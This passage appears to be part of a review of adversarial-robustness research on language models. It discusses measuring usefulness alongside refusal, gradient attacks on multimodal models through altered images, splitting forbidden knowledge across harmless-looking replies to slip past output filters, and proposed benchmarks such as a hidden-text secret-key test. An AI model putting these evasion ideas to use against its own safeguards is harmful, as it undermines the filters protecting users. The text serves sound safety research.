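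A test of a language model's robustness must also measure its usefulness, because a model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. For a classifier, clean accuracy on one set of images measures this. People use language models for so many tasks that no single figure covers them all, and the accuracy lost to a defence therefore has no clear definition. Many of the most widely used models are also closed, and their developers update them without notice, so researchers who repeat an experiment may be testing a different model.

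### Objections to the case

These points show that progress is hard to measure, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack than older ones, but they argue that resisting typical attacks is different from resisting the worst one, and that most models still fail under determined attack.

They also discuss the view that the language problem is simpler in one respect. A classifier has to recognize guacamole and never label a cat as guacamole, so it must get the context right every time. A language model might only have to avoid certain content, whatever the context. But people can express the same knowledge in many ways and spread it over several harmless-looking replies, so a list of forbidden outputs would not be enough.

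Another objection is that a developer does not need a robust model if other parts of the system catch its failures. The deployed systems in the previous section support this objection, since their layered protection stopped attacks that a classifier alone would not have. Rando and colleagues agree that filters and monitoring protect users, but worry that outsiders cannot properly test a complicated, secret system, and that its apparent safety may come from secrecy alone.

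### Models that accept images

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text, which brings back part of the original problem. Pixel values are continuous, so an attacker who knows the weights can again follow a gradient, and an evaluator can limit the allowed changes to a norm ball around the picture. In 2023, Carlini and others found that such models were easy to attack through pictures, when automated attacks through text were still weak. Experience with image classifiers therefore applies directly to these models.

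The output is still free text, so success remains hard to define. Researchers can score the model like a classifier if it only has to name the object in a picture, but they need a judge if it has to describe a scene or give advice.

As with image classifiers, assuming that attackers make only small changes is realistic only in some cases. A user who wants a forbidden answer can upload any picture and gains nothing by keeping the change invisible. Small changes matter more when one person supplies the picture and another relies on the model's description of it, because a visibly altered picture might arouse suspicion.

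### The call for simpler goals

Schwinn and colleagues conclude that academic researchers should study smaller, measurable problems, though they do not want everyone to stop working on realistic attacks. They object that current tests combine several unsolved problems, so nobody can tell which part of a result comes from the attack, the model or the judge.

One suggestion is to test a single, easily recognised kind of output, such as slurs. A program can detect slurs far more reliably than it can judge harm in general, so researchers could train a model never to use them and count the failures without a judge. Some current tests combine toxic language and copyright violations in one score, which makes a model look less robust than it is if its developer never tried to stop it from quoting books.

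Schwinn and colleagues also suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a particular hidden text. The evaluator then knows that a successful input exists and can see immediately whether an attack has found one. For attacks within a norm ball, the evaluator usually doesn't know whether a successful input exists. Schwinn and colleagues also call for public leaderboards and for experiments on open models whose weights stay fixed.

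Rando and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, that a simple goal can draw attention away from the real one. Image defences that did well against norm-bounded changes failed against colour changes, bad weather and patches. A model could likewise become very good at protecting a secret key while remaining easy to misuse in other ways. Rapid progress could also make results on small open models obsolete before anyone applies them. Rando and colleagues still favour well-defined problems for scientific understanding, but they think demonstrating a danger in a product is worthwhile even if nobody can define the harm precisely.

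### Habits of evaluation and usable defences

A decade of work on norm balls has not produced defences that others could use, which weakens the case for treating them as a small model of AI safety. Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 defences published at leading conferences that adaptive attacks broke. Certification is already hard to scale for images, and it is harder for language models, which are larger and lack the bounded set of inputs that a proof requires.

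Researchers learned to state what the attacker may do, to design attacks for the defence at hand, and to distrust a defence that only its inventors have tested. These habits are the main thing that carried over. They proved useful in Go, where testing against the original attacker alone would have suggested that KataGo's flaw was gone. They are harder to keep up for language models, where Schwinn and colleagues expect fewer independent tests because attacks take far more time and computing power.

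Adversarial training is a partial exception, since developers of language models do train them on known attacks. The Go results suggest that this will protect well against familiar attacks and much less against new ones. Another common protection is a separate classifier that checks the model's inputs and outputs. Detectors of adversarial images failed repeatedly, but Schwinn and colleagues report strong results for such classifiers on text. They suggest that classifiers work better there because a harmful request or reply has a meaning that a filter can recognise, while a small pixel perturbation has none.
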